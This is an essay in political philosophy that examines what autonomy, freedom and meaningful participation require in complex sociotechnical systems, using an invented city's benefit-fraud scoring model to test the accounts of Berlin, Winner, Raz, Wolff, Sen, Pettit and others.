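# Human freedom and autonomy in complex sociotechnical systems, and what they require of AI oversight

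## What autonomy, control and participation mean in large technical systems

Autonomy is self-government by a person or a group, according to values that are their own. In ancient Greece the word described city-states that ran their own affairs and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, nobody explicitly applied it to persons, with one exception. Philosophers today mostly apply it to individuals. Both senses matter for people who live inside sociotechnical systems, such as tax offices and electricity grids, in which people, organisations, rules and machines together produce results that none of them produces alone. The political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, stressed that such systems have "human beings fully present, acting, and thinking" inside them. These systems are puzzling because everyone inside them is making choices, yet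 the whole may still produce a result that nobody chose.

### Freedom and autonomy

Freedom means having options open and not being subject to another's will, though accounts differ on which matters more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, the ability to act on one's desires, from autonomy, which concerns whether those desires are one's own. The encyclopedia's *Positive and Negative Liberty* gives the example of a smoker driving across town to the tobacconist. No roadblock stops her and nobody tells her where to turn, but she still isn't governing herself, because she is acting on a craving she would love to be rid of and will probably miss a train she cares about.

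Most accounts of autonomy require competence (the person can reason and control themselves) and authenticity (their motives are their own and don't come from manipulation). People can also be autonomous in one part of life and not in another, so *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, a chapter in a book on algorithmic decision systems, distinguishes local autonomy from global autonomy, which concerns a person's life as a whole. The chapter adds the complication of adaptive preferences, where people come to want what they already have. For example, an employer keeps promoting an employee's equally qualified colleagues because the employee is too useful in their current job, and after a while the employee decides that management never looked very attractive anyway. It's hard to say that this preference is autonomous.

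Isaiah Berlin's lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969, first published in 1958) draws a different distinction, between negative and positive liberty. Negative liberty is the area within which nobody interferes with a person. Positive liberty is being one's own master, and it concerns who governs. People can have one without the other, since an easygoing despot may leave his subjects alone and a democracy may take away many of its citizens' liberties. Berlin worried more about positive liberty, because rulers who claim to speak for people's "real" selves can coerce them and call it liberation. But he took seriously the wish behind it, which he described as the wish to govern oneself "or at any rate to participate in the process". Participating is very different from governing oneself, because someone in a city of half a million may take part in governing it and still have almost no control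 over what it does.

Later philosophers, including Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner, argued that domination also makes people unfree. People are dominated when they are subject to a power that could interfere with them at will, even if it never does. A slave, for example, is unfree even if a kind master doesn't interfere for years.

### A city that scores benefit claims

An invented case helps distinguish the terms. A city pays housing benefit to 40,000 households. Every month, a statistical model scores each claim by how closely it resembles past overpaid claims, and the 200 highest-scoring claims go to a team of officials. An official reads each file and either clears the claim or opens an investigation, during which the city withholds payment.

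Three people have their autonomy at stake here. The claimant works irregular shifts, so her income varies and her score is high. For her, the issue is whether she can plan her own life and answer an accusation when it arrives. The official signs the decision and has to wonder whether it is really the official's own or the model's. The official also serves as the city's human oversight, meaning the arrangements by which people monitor, correct, override or stop an AI system. The citizen may never have heard of the model, but the city runs it in the citizen's name, so the group sense of autonomy applies, which concerns whether the people of the city govern what it does. The interests of the three can conflict. Giving the official more discretion also gives the official more power over the claimant, and citizens firmly in charge might use their power to make her life harder.

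A person or group controls an outcome when it depends reliably on what they want and would have been different had they wanted something else. Suppose the claimant hopes the city won't investigate her claim, and it doesn't. If she had instead suspected that the city was paying her too little and wanted it to check her file, it still wouldn't have done so. She therefore had no control over the outcome, even though it was the one she wanted.

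The official has direct control over a single case if clearing the claim settles it. Citizens can have indirect control, where others act but the citizens' preferences determine what they do. If the council would drop the model as soon as most voters turned against it, the voters together control whether the city uses it. A single voter has only influence, which means making some difference to a decision without being able to settle it.

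Voice, which is weaker still, is the chance to state one's view to whoever decides, whether or not anything changes as a result. A comment box on the claim form gives the claimant voice, and if officials sometimes clear a claim because of what they read there, it gives her influence as well. Meaningful participation requires adequate information and a real chance of influencing the decision, which is more than a comment box provides but less than control. Suppose the city shows thirty claimants the model's error rates before it renews the contract, and the council has to answer their objections in public before it votes. The vote may still go against the claimants, but their participation was meaningful only if they could have changed some part of the decision.

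Elections, like panels, can easily appear to meet that condition without meeting it. Claimants are a minority of the city's voters, and they could vote in every election and lose each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on liberty uses the example of a permanent, oppressed minority to challenge the idea that people are free because they belong to a democracy and vote in it.

### Why complexity makes trouble

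Most of these distinctions would hardly matter in a village where one clerk paid out relief, because people would know whom to argue with. Winner's book is about how that stops being true in large technical systems. He tried to find a sensible version of the old fear that technology has run out of control, one that doesn't require machines to have wills.

Part of the trouble is that many people contribute to each decision. In the benefits city, a vendor built the model, an analyst chose the data, a committee set the cut-off at 200 and an official opened the file. A claimant who loses a month's rent to a mistake may find nobody who can truthfully say "I did this". Winner describes a presidential panel of the late 1960s that tried to find out where the Pentagon made its important decisions, and often couldn't. Complex organisations, he wrote, are "vast webs of extenuating circumstances". Those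 close to an act were only following procedure, while those far from it didn't know about it. Winner was writing about blame, but the point also applies to autonomy, because anyone who wants a different result needs to find a person whose decision would produce one.

A system's speed and momentum can prevent even the person formally in charge from controlling it. On August 1, 1914, hours after ordering Germany's mobilisation, Kaiser Wilhelm told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west, because a message from London had raised hopes of keeping France out of the war. Moltke answered that it could not be done. A single army corps, one of forty, needed 6,010 railway cars, and the arrangements had taken a year to work out. Winner takes the story from the historian Barbara Tuchman, who also points to evidence that the plan could have been stopped. The Kaiser had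 the authority, and quite possibly the means, but he didn't know enough to contradict his general that afternoon. The benefits official could be in the same position if the city began to score claims daily and withhold payment until somebody reviewed them. The official could still reverse any decision, but by then the claimant's rent would be late.

Speed also makes these systems harder to understand, and Winner distinguishes two layers of complexity. Manifest complexity is the visible tangle of departments and specialists, too many for anyone to keep in mind at once. Concealed complexity arises when a computer takes over work that clerks used to do in plain view. Winner argues that people who live among systems they don't understand become passive about what those systems are for. This is his reply to the obvious objection that nobody has to understand an airline to fly, and that not having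 to understand it leaves time for other things.

Autonomy probably requires people to understand only the parts of a system they might have reason to object to, not the whole system. A passenger who can't explain a jet engine has lost nothing that affects how she runs her life, as long as someone competent checks the engine. The claimant is worse off, because if she can't find out that irregular wages raised her score, she doesn't know what to contest.

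The political scientist Charles Lindblom had a stronger reason for not worrying. He thought nobody needs to see the whole system, because agencies move in small steps, and when one agency neglects an interest, another usually looks out for it. Winner answers that nothing guarantees this result, and that small steps can just as easily add up to a mess. Neither can say in general which will happen. The question is more definite in the benefits city, where we can ask whether anyone with power looks out for people who work irregular shifts.

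Dependence makes all of this harder to escape. Winner observes that people who rely on a system for their existence, without understanding or controlling it, are in no position to change it. The claimant can't go to another provider, and the city can't easily stop using the system once it has dismissed the investigators who used to choose files by hand. The claimant's dependence also subjects her to domination, because even a lenient benefits office holds a power over her that she can't refuse.

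Winner's most original idea is reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". His best example is American college entrance tests, in which students filled in squares in pencil for a computer to score. This format couldn't measure how well students wrote. Students and teachers learned which skills raised scores, and by the 1970s there was real concern that basic writing was getting worse. Teachers were telling the testing organisation that schools wouldn't value writing unless it was tested. Winner saw the same pattern in whole organisations. After putting people on the Moon, NASA looked for new missions that would justify keeping its people and equipment together.

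The benefits city, for example, might set out to pay every household the right amount. Past investigators looked for overpayments, so those are what the records contain and what the model can find. After two years, the department reports its success as money recovered per hour of investigation, and councillors argue about whether the figure should be higher. By then the goal no longer covers underpaid households, although nobody voted to exclude them.

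Reverse adaptation is a more serious problem for a theory of autonomy than hidden decisions or missed deadlines. Those problems keep people from getting what they want, while reverse adaptation changes what they want. If citizens come to want whatever the model is good at delivering, results will match their preferences, and anyone who judges autonomy by that match alone will conclude that the city fully respects it.

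Winner picked vivid cases that fit his argument, so they show that ends can change to suit the means, but not how often this happens. Seymour Melman, a critic of the American military economy, objected that talk of runaway technology distracts from the identifiable people at the top, and Winner conceded that criticisms of this kind make a lot of sense. The head of the benefits department, for example, may be delighted with the new figure and have every reason to defend it. But someone can profit from a shift in goals that nobody planned, so both explanations can be true.

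### The question, and what evidence can settle

There are three answers to what the claimant, the official and the citizen would need in order to be autonomous inside a system that none of them fully understands or directs. The first is that they need control over outcomes through their own choices. The second is that outcomes need only follow their preferences reliably, whoever makes the decisions. The third is that they need a real part in the decisions, even those they can't settle.

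In *What Tech Futurists Get Wrong About Human Autonomy*, Siddarth and Nabben contrast two views of autonomy among people who build technology. They write that AI enthusiasts promise an "autonomy of outcome" with little human decision-making, while enthusiasts for blockchain (shared digital ledgers that no single party runs) want an "autonomy of process". They think both groups are pursuing the wrong goal, because they believe meaningful independence exists only among people who depend on one another.

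Experiments can't settle which answer is right. Berlin opened his lecture by saying that where people agree on ends, the only questions left are about means, and experts or machines can settle those. But people don't agree on what autonomy is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy calls the concept "essentially contested", which means roughly that arguing over its meaning is part of the moral and political argument it belongs to. Philosophers therefore have to judge each account by applying it to cases like the claimant's and considering whether the conclusions are acceptable.

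But philosophers can't determine whether the official ever overrules the score. The city needs records to find that out, or an experiment in which some officials see the score and others don't. Mathematical models can show how fast one voter's chance of deciding an election shrinks as the electorate grows, given assumptions about how everyone else votes, but they can't settle whether that chance measures anything worth calling autonomy. Surveys can find out what people value and how much control they feel they have. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on liberty points out, a happy person may feel free without being free, and someone whose preferences have adapted to their circumstances will report no complaint. Court cases and records of public participation show what happened to the people who sued or turned up, who may not be typical.

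Winner doubted that more data would help much, and proposed disconnecting a system for a while to study what people miss. The city in the benefits example could switch off its model for three months. It would learn how officials choose files without a score, and how much overpaid money they fail to find. To learn whether claimants were more autonomous during that time, it would have to decide beforehand what to count as autonomy.

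Facts about people's lives can count against a theory of autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy, any plausible account of basic autonomy has to include most adults who are neither seriously ill nor living under oppression. If ordinary people in large systems almost never met an account's conditions, its defenders would have to loosen those conditions or maintain that ordinary life in such systems is oppressive. Winner, who called the picture of an informed, self-determining populace choosing its own ends a "pathetic fantasy", was close to the second position.

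## Philosophical arguments that autonomy requires control over outcomes

Anyone who says autonomy requires control has to say how much control, and over what. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), argued that it requires a moderate amount. He described autonomous people as part authors of their own lives, which they shape through a long series of decisions. They are only part authors because nobody chooses their parents or the state of the economy. Raz thought autonomy also requires an adequate range of options, independence from coercion and manipulation, and certain mental abilities, such as the ability to plan.

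Raz used two imaginary people to explain what counts as an adequate range of options. A man falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there, with enough food to keep him alive. He can decide little more than whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her day and night, so every decision she makes is about survival. Raz thought that neither was autonomous, even though both make choices all the time, because the man has only trivial choices and the woman has only desperate ones.

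The claimant in the benefits city starts to resemble the woman on the island once the city withholds her rent money. She spends her evenings collecting payslips and pleading with her landlord, and she puts off deciding whether to train for a better job. But the city could fix this without giving her any say over the model, by paying her until an official found something wrong. On Raz's account, she needs some control over the course of her own life, but that doesn't obviously include control over the benefits office, as long as the office leaves her decent options and doesn't coerce her.

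Marina Oshana goes further in *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006), arguing that autonomous people have actual power over their own affairs and that no attitude can make up for lacking it. One of her examples is a man who freely chose to become a slave, has thought about it carefully and is content. Oshana concludes that he isn't autonomous, because he can't change his life unless his master agrees. The claimant might likewise approve of fraud checks and think the officials decent. On Oshana's account she would still lack autonomy over her housing, because the office can stop her rent next month and she can't do anything about it in time.

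The philosopher John Christman objected that accounts like Oshana's deny autonomy to people who accept authority after careful thought, such as members of strict religious communities. Oshana can reply that a life can be good and freely chosen without being autonomous. That seems right about the slave, but it is harder to accept about everyone with a landlord and an employer. Her account is more plausible if power over one's affairs is a matter of degree.

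### Unanimous consent

Robert Paul Wolff's demanding standard of autonomy led him to anarchism. In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), he treated autonomy as a duty to work out for oneself what one ought to do. Autonomous people can take advice, but only by checking the reasoning themselves, as mathematicians follow each other's proofs, and not on trust, as we accept an explorer's description of a place we can't visit. They never obey a command just because it is a command. A passenger on a sinking ship may do what the captain says because confusion would lead to deaths, but would follow another passenger for the same reason if everyone else were doing so. States claim a right to obedience simply because they are in charge, so Wolff thought their authority conflicts with everyone's duty to be autonomous.

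Wolff found one solution, unanimous direct democracy. Everybody votes on every law, and a single vote against defeats it, so people live only under laws that they have personally willed. They may still dislike the results. In Wolff's example, a community unanimously adopts rules for compulsory arbitration, and a member later loses a case under them. The member has to accept the ruling, but it rests on principles that the member willed.

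On this account, the claimant's autonomy depends little on what the city does to her. If she and everyone else voted for the scoring model, she is still autonomous when it costs her a month's rent. She would not be autonomous in submitting to a model the city had adopted over her objection, even if it never flagged her.

Unanimity also lets her block policies but not enact them on her own. She could stop the model by voting against it, but she couldn't create housing benefit by voting for it, because any taxpayer who disliked the idea could veto it. Wolff admitted that the rule works only where people already agree about most important things, as in some utopian communities, or where they all profit enough from staying together.

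Wolff thought that the usual compromises fail. He accepted a proxy who votes as instructed, but elected representatives vote on matters that nobody raised during the campaign, and voters rarely find a candidate who shares their views. With three options for a farm bill, four for medical care, two for the military draft and three for civil rights, there are 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 72 possible platforms and only a handful of candidates. It also doesn't help if parliament happens to pass a law that a citizen likes. "It does not matter that I am pleased with the outcome after the fact," Wolff wrote. Some theorists say that everyone promised at the start to follow the majority. Wolff called such a promise "voluntary slavery" and answered that they might as well have promised to obey a new dictator chosen by lot every day.

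Wolff thought that technology could make representatives unnecessary. He proposed, "a good deal more than half in earnest", attaching a voting machine to every television set. The machines would record thumbprints and send votes to a computer in Washington. Every evening all stations would broadcast a debate, with briefings on technical questions and an official Public Dissenter to present unusual views, and every Friday the nation would vote. Wolff expected chaos at first, and then a growing sense of responsibility as people saw that their votes made a difference. That's doubtful, since one vote among a hundred million almost never decides anything. The Friday votes would also go by simple majority, so people who lost would still not control the outcome. The claimant could watch every debate and vote against the model, and it would stay in use if the majority supported it.

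Wolff rejected Jean-Jacques Rousseau's defence of majority rule but took it seriously. Rousseau argued that citizens in an assembly all want the common good and vote on what will achieve it. Those who lose the vote were therefore mistaken about how to get what they want, and the majority saves them from their mistake. Wolff compares them to a traveller who wants the Boston train, misunderstands the conductor and runs for the Philadelphia one. If the conductor pushes him onto the right train, he gets what he wants, though not what he chose. The comparison works for voting only if the majority knows what the common good requires as reliably as a conductor knows the tracks, and majorities often don't. But the traveller reaches Boston because someone else acted on what he wanted, and it isn't obvious that he has lost any freedom he cared about.

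### What a person would have chosen

The economist Amartya Sen thought that people often enjoy liberty through what others do for them. He came to the subject through a 1970 theorem about rules that turn individual preferences into a ranking for society. Sen proved that no such rule can guarantee a consistent ranking if it must accept whatever preferences people have, rank x above y whenever everyone prefers x, and let at least two people each decide something within their own personal sphere.

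Amartya Sen's example involves a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would least like nobody to. Suppose each person's preference settles whether they read the book or nobody does. Lewd reading it then ranks above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. But both people prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the ranking is circular. Guaranteeing each person even a small sphere of control can therefore conflict with choosing what everybody prefers.

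The theorem left open what it means to decide something. In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) distinguishes two readings. On the narrower reading, a person has to be able to choose between A and B. On the broader one, it is enough that what the person would have chosen determines which happens. Sen defended the broader reading with the case of an unconscious patient. The doctors know that the patient would refuse a treatment and withhold it, although they think this makes recovery less likely. Sen thought this served the patient's liberty well, even though the patient did nothing, and concluded that to see liberty "exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate".

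Sen called this indirect liberty and thought modern societies depend on it. Police who prevent street crime serve the liberty of people who don't want to be mugged, even though the police exercise the control. According to a Queen's University summary of his lecture there, Sen entirely rejected the attempt to divide liberty into pieces of individual control.

If the patient left written instructions, defenders of direct control can easily answer that writing them was a choice, which still governs what happens, as a will does after a death. Even Wolff could accept doctors who follow instructions exactly, since he accepted proxies who do. The case supports Sen only if the patient left no instructions and the doctors worked out what the patient would have wanted. Wolff and Sen disagree about that case, because Wolff denied that citizens are autonomous when a representative votes as he imagines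 they would have liked. Sen's view seems better for medicine, where the alternative is that doctors do what they think best. It may be worse for legislation, where voters could answer for themselves.

Other critics rejected Sen's whole approach. Robert Nozick held that rights let each person fix certain features of the world, and that society then chooses among the remaining possibilities. Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, also argued that Sen had mischaracterised liberty, and that a later defence of the theorem failed. If liberty is only about what people may do, then doctors who correctly guess a patient's wishes are considerate but do not preserve the patient's liberty. The city could likewise respect the claimant's liberty by letting her fill in the form as she pleased, whatever it then did with the form. On Sen's view, it also matters to her liberty whether an official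 who notices that her benefit looks too low orders a check because she would have wanted one.

Sen was less concerned with who does the choosing than with whether a person has alternatives. Economists usually judge a set of options by the best one in it, so by this standard a consumer who loses all the others has lost nothing. Sen (1987) disagreed in *Freedom of Choice*, arguing that people who fast and people who starve both go without food, but only those who are fasting could have eaten. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen describes Natasha, who has decided to go out for the evening. Authoritarian guardians violate her freedom if they order her to stay in, and also if they order her to go out, even though she was going anyway.

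One explanation is that Natasha would have had to go out even if she had wanted to stay in. But suppose that every night the guardians find out what she would choose and then order her to do it. What happens now depends on what she would have chosen, so she has indirect liberty on the broader reading. Most people would still find this an intolerable way to live. Either freedom requires more than indirect liberty, or these guardians differ from the doctors in some relevant way.

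### When a preference is decisive

Pettit agrees with Sen that freedom requires decisive preference but not necessarily decisive choice. He defines a preference as a present disposition to choose in a certain way, including in situations that may never arise, so preferences can be fairly sophisticated. For example, the claimant may want officials to leave her file alone but to open it if they have real evidence against her, because she wants honest checks to cover everyone.

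Pettit stresses that people must get what they prefer because they prefer it. They can also get it by luck. The city investigates 200 of 40,000 claims a month. If it chose them at random, a claimant who wanted to be left alone would have a 99.5% chance of avoiding investigation in any given month and about a 94% chance over a year, but she would have no control over the outcome. The actual claimant has a high score and worse odds, and whether she avoids investigation in a given month depends partly on how other people's claims score.

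A person can act under the control of someone else's preference in many ways. A solicitor might follow a client's instructions, or guess what the client wants, knowing that bad guesses will lose the client. In other cases, nobody consults the client at all. Rules or incentives produce results the client likes, and the client accepts the arrangement only for that reason and would change it if the results stopped matching those preferences. Pettit calls this virtual control. In *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* (2009), he adds that both direct and indirect control can be either active or virtual. A tenant who pays her rent out of habit, but would reconsider if money ran short, has direct control that is mostly virtual. Control is indirect but active when an investor phones a broker with orders every morning.

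To have virtual control, the claimant would have to notice when results went wrong and be able to correct them. She can't easily notice if nobody tells her that irregular wages raised her score. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that claimants have virtual control, because it requires that people accept an arrangement because it serves them, and people who have given up don't complain either. It would be more informative to find out what changed the last time claimants complained.

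Pettit also requires a preference to be decisive whatever its content. Someone who gets A when they want A, but wouldn't get B if they wanted B, isn't free to choose between them. The argument for this comes from Berlin. If freedom were just getting what one wants, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison, even though the guards would still stop him if he tried to leave. Since nobody becomes free that way, freedom has to depend partly on what would have happened if the prisoner had wanted something else.

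The claimant could adapt too, by taking a steady job that pays less than her irregular shifts and persuading herself that she never liked the shifts. Her score would fall, and she would get what she wanted every month. Officials who measured only satisfaction would record this as a success. The veto that Wolff would give her also fails Pettit's condition, because it works only when she wants nothing to happen.

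Some philosophers doubt that independence of content is worth much. Pettit expects critics such as Richard Arneson to say that, for people who are well fed and healthy, being able to starve instead is a luxury, and a harmful one if it means that some people do starve. He concedes that the argument from content is unlikely to persuade them. *Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom* examines a different reply from Olsaretti (2005), who argues that people are most likely to endorse the valuable things in their lives if they are also free to forgo them. Psychologists could help determine whether closing off only the bad options makes people endorse the good ones less.

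Pettit puts more weight on independence of favour. Suppose a servant can choose A or B, but only because a powerful master allows it. Pettit thinks this isn't freedom either, and he adapts Berlin's argument to show why. A servant who constantly annoys the master rarely gets anything. If favour were enough for freedom, that servant could become free by learning to flatter the master or getting better at hiding things from him, and it seems absurd to call that liberation.

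The parallel with the prisoner isn't exact, though, because a prisoner who comes to like prison still can't leave, while a servant who learns to flatter can do more than before, much like someone who has learned to drive. We could say that the servant has gained some freedom by giving up some self-respect. Pettit has a better argument in his example of an oil-rich potentate who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poor subjects. They get generous supplies of food, excellent foreign teachers, subsidised helicopters and flights to the best hospitals abroad. He lets them decline any of it, and he will probably go on being generous. But they have all of this only because he happens to feel generous. In a variation, the subjects have to fawn on the potentate and his family to keep the benefits, which Pettit expects most people to find repellent.

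Pettit's argument won't convince people who care only about how likely the subjects are to eat. A drought could end the free food just as a change in the ruler's mood could, and a reliable ruler might feed people better than an unstable parliament. Pettit therefore has to claim that depending on someone's will is worse than depending on the weather. This is easier to believe when people have to grovel than when the ruler wants nothing from them, as might be true of a benevolent AI.

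Independence of favour explains what is wrong with Natasha's attentive guardians. They order what she would have chosen only for as long as they feel like it, whereas doctors who ignore a patient's wishes can be taken to court. It also explains the problem with relying on a kind official. Suppose the claimant encloses a polite note with every form and never asks for a supervisor, and the official always clears her claim. If she wanted a check for underpayment, the official would arrange that too. Her preferences decide what happens, whatever they are, but only while the official likes her. If the city had to keep paying until it proved an overpayment, and she could appeal to a tribunal that the department didn't run, she could be rude to the official without putting her payments at risk.

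Pettit thinks it would be unsafe for the city to guarantee everyone's housing and let nobody opt out, because an agency with the power to stop people from opting out presumably also has the power to stop them from opting in, so people would have to stay on good terms with it. This is plausible if a ruler imposes the requirement, but less so if a law does. A compulsory schooling law prevents parents from keeping their children at home, and it can also prevent a head teacher from turning those children away.

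Pettit connects independence of favour with the older republican idea of freedom as the absence of domination. He argues that reformers such as Jeremy Bentham and William Paley gave up this idea when they began to count women and servants among the people whose freedom the state should promote. Ending domination for everyone would have meant overturning the law of marriage and employment, whereas a wife with a kindly husband was already free if freedom required only that nobody interfered with her.

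### Luck and effort

Sen wanted societies to judge people's lives by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as being healthy or taking part in public life, rather than by their goods or happiness. The philosopher G. A. Cohen agreed that something between goods and happiness matters, but thought Sen made it far too active by giving capability "an athletic character". *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* (Begon, 2015) recounts Cohen's examples. Babies get nourishment from food without exercising any capability, and adults are healthier where there is no malaria, whether or not they did anything to get rid of it.

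Pettit replies that Cohen mistook decisive preference for decisive choice. If freedom meant decisive choice, free people would have to be constantly busy with their own affairs, but decisive preference doesn't require this. Pettit also thinks Cohen overlooked that capability is attractive because people who have it don't depend on favours. Cohen had written that people have access to anything they actually have, however they got it. By that standard, the potentate's subjects lack nothing. Pettit suspects that Cohen hadn't considered such cases, and doubts that many people would accept the conclusion once they had.

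Cohen had another objection, which is harder to answer. In a review, *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (1994), he accused Sen of counting people as free when the world merely happens to suit them. In a passage Begon quotes, Cohen distinguishes between getting the result one wants and bringing it about oneself, both of which people may value about using their freedom. Cohen thought that bringing the result about oneself sometimes doesn't matter much, but that getting it without any control shouldn't count as freedom. Pettit defends only the example of the police and doesn't try to answer the general charge.

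His defence is that citizens generally want the police to prevent street crime, and the police do so because citizens want it. If the police stopped responding to citizens' preferences, citizens would force them to change. A person who shares the common preference therefore gets safe streets through control rather than luck.

But the argument shows only that citizens have control together. If one person's wishes about policing changed, the police would carry on as before. Pettit more or less admits this when he describes such freedom as existing "only at a very modest level and in a collective form". The lack of individual control hardly matters with muggings, because almost everyone wants them prevented, but it matters a great deal to the claimant. Most citizens want less fraud, and the city responds to them. She also wants her rent to arrive while somebody checks her file, which people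 who have never claimed benefits may not think about. She can rely on their control to protect her only when her interests coincide with theirs.

Begon accepts Cohen's view that freedom requires control but denies that this is a problem for Sen's approach. People can benefit from things they did nothing to bring about, but Begon thinks governments should aim to give people control, because otherwise officials would decide what is good for them. One of Begon's examples is a disabled woman who can go out whenever she likes because somebody always helps her. Sen thought her capability was the same whether her helpers were volunteers or servants who had to obey her. Begon disagrees, because the volunteers might stop coming and the woman might have to work to keep their goodwill.

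Begon goes further and argues that people should control which opportunities exist, as well as which ones they take. Olsaretti had thought this implausible in the case of malaria, where the aim should be to eradicate the disease, not to give people control over whether it is present. Begon accepts that people should have control even in this case. But two neighbours who disagree about draining a swamp can't both control whether it gets drained. Nobody can have individual control over a shared environment, and a benefits system is much more like a shared environment than like personal equipment such as a wheelchair.

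### Control that people share

Pettit describes several ways citizens can control a government without running it. Politicians may fear how voters will react. Activists may speak for people like themselves, who accept this because it serves them. Rules can also make people in power share the harm their decisions cause. For example, if the city paid councillors through the same model and withheld their pay whenever it flagged them, the council would probably care a lot about false alarms.

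In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit argues that a state can coerce its citizens without dominating them if they share equally in control over those in power. But if an equal share meant only an equal vote, the claimant might lose every time. Pettit's republicanism therefore relies on courts and other ways to contest decisions, as well as on elections. An appeal lets the claimant contest the decision in her own case whatever the majority prefers, although it doesn't let her decide whether the city uses the model.

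Shared control doesn't protect people against what Winner called reverse adaptation, in which a system shapes people's goals, as when the city's voters come to care about money recovered per hour. Suppose the council would have told officials to look for underpayments if citizens had wanted that, and nobody could have stopped it. The citizens would then get what they wanted, whatever it was, without depending on anyone's favour. They meet all of Pettit's conditions, even though the system has shaped their goals. Berlin's prisoner could discover the problem by trying to leave, but the citizens would find that the city did everything they asked. A theory of autonomy therefore also needs a condition about where preferences come from.

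Partial improvements also pose a difficulty for Pettit's 2009 essay, which suggests treating freedom as a status that people have when institutions include and protect them equally. In *Amartya Sen*, a 2010 review of the book in which the essay appeared, Andrew I. Cohen objected that this status doesn't come in degrees. People who gained the right to vote, but still couldn't own a business, divorce or travel as others could, would be no freer than before. By the same reasoning, if the city gave claimants an appeal but still left them with fewer protections than other citizens, they would have gained no freedom, and most of them would surely disagree. Pettit's 2001 account handles this better because it allows people to be more or less independent of favour. An appeal makes it harder for the department to get its way against a claimant, so it gives her some freedom even if other citizens have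 more.

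## Philosophical arguments that taking part can be enough

Control over outcomes is worth less to people if the system has also shaped which outcomes they want. Endorsement accounts of autonomy start from this problem and hold that people are autonomous if, on reflection, they would accept their own motives and how those motives arose. Someone could meet this condition while having very little control over outcomes.

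### Accepting one's own motives

Harry Frankfurt introduced the basic idea in 1971 by comparing drug addicts. One addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for this kind of preference about which desire should move one to act. Another addict, whom he called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him. Both take the drug, but only the unwilling addict has sided against his craving. In a passage quoted in Pomona College course notes, Frankfurt wrote that this addict can describe what moves him as "a force other than his own". Frankfurt was writing about free will, but philosophers later absorbed his theory into their work on autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

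Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar theory, used the story of Odysseus to show how little outward control autonomy requires. Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release when he hears the Sirens. He can't move or give orders, yet he is governing himself, because he is acting on the desire he wants to act on. The claimant in the benefits city might ask for her rent to go straight to her landlord because she doesn't trust herself with the money. On this view, giving up some control over her income would make her more autonomous.

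Accepting a desire is hard to define. If it only means acknowledging that the desire is one's own, the unwilling addict can do that too. If it means approving of the desire, then nobody is autonomous with respect to their faults, although an official is surely responsible for having a short temper. Partly because of this problem, Dworkin stopped requiring approval and required only that people be able to ask whether they identify with a desire.

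There is also a regress, because someone who manipulates a person's desires could manipulate the person's opinion of those desires. Checking that opinion would take a third level of reflection, then a fourth. John Christman tried to stop the regress by looking at the history of a person's desires. On his 1991 account, a desire is a person's own if they didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention to it, as long as nothing was distorting their reflection.

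Christman's test can detect what Winner called reverse adaptation, which Pettit's conditions missed. The city's voters have come to care about money recovered per hour. They could ask themselves whether they would have accepted this goal if they had seen it develop from records that contained only overpayments. Many would probably say no. Some would not mind, but it is hard to tell whether they have thought about it or have absorbed the goal too thoroughly to question it.

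### The contented slave

Oshana's contented slave is a problem for endorsement accounts because he has thought carefully about his life and accepts it. Feminist philosophers have mostly argued over a less extreme case, Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites his guests and moves to a new city for his job. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. Andrea Westlund points out that she seems not at all ambivalent about this, so she appears to pass Frankfurt's test, yet many feminists doubt that she is autonomous.

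Some philosophers respond by restricting what people can autonomously want. The strictest version holds that a preference for servility is never autonomous, while a milder one requires self-respect. Both count the Deferential Wife as lacking autonomy, but they risk reserving autonomy for people whose way of life the philosopher approves of. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. The women know that this limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the propriety and standing it gives them. Narayan thinks we should count a normal adult's choices as autonomous unless the person is seriously impaired or somebody literally coerces them. She intends this standard partly to limit state interference, and it suits that purpose better than working out what oppression does to people.

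Westlund replies that people can be autonomously committed to norms that subordinate them, provided they are prepared to answer to others for that commitment. A wife who defers to her husband may be autonomous if she can explain why and takes objections seriously, but not if she can only repeat what he thinks. This is an improvement because it looks for a sign of self-government without dictating which values people must hold. The test would be hard to apply fairly, though, since articulate people would pass more easily.

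Endorsement theorists can also concede that something is badly wrong with the slave's situation but argue that he is unfree because he has a master, not because of his motives. This is probably their best reply, but it limits what we can learn from their theory about large systems. Even if all 40,000 households in the benefits city sincerely accepted the scoring model, the office would still dominate them.

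### Agreeing with a decision and affecting it

*Rule Over None*, a two-part article by Niko Kolodny from 2014, draws a related distinction between whether a political decision corresponds to a citizen's views and whether those views influenced it. A citizen who agrees with a dictator gets decisions that correspond to her views, but she has no influence over them. A voter on the losing side has had a little influence, even though the decision went against her views.

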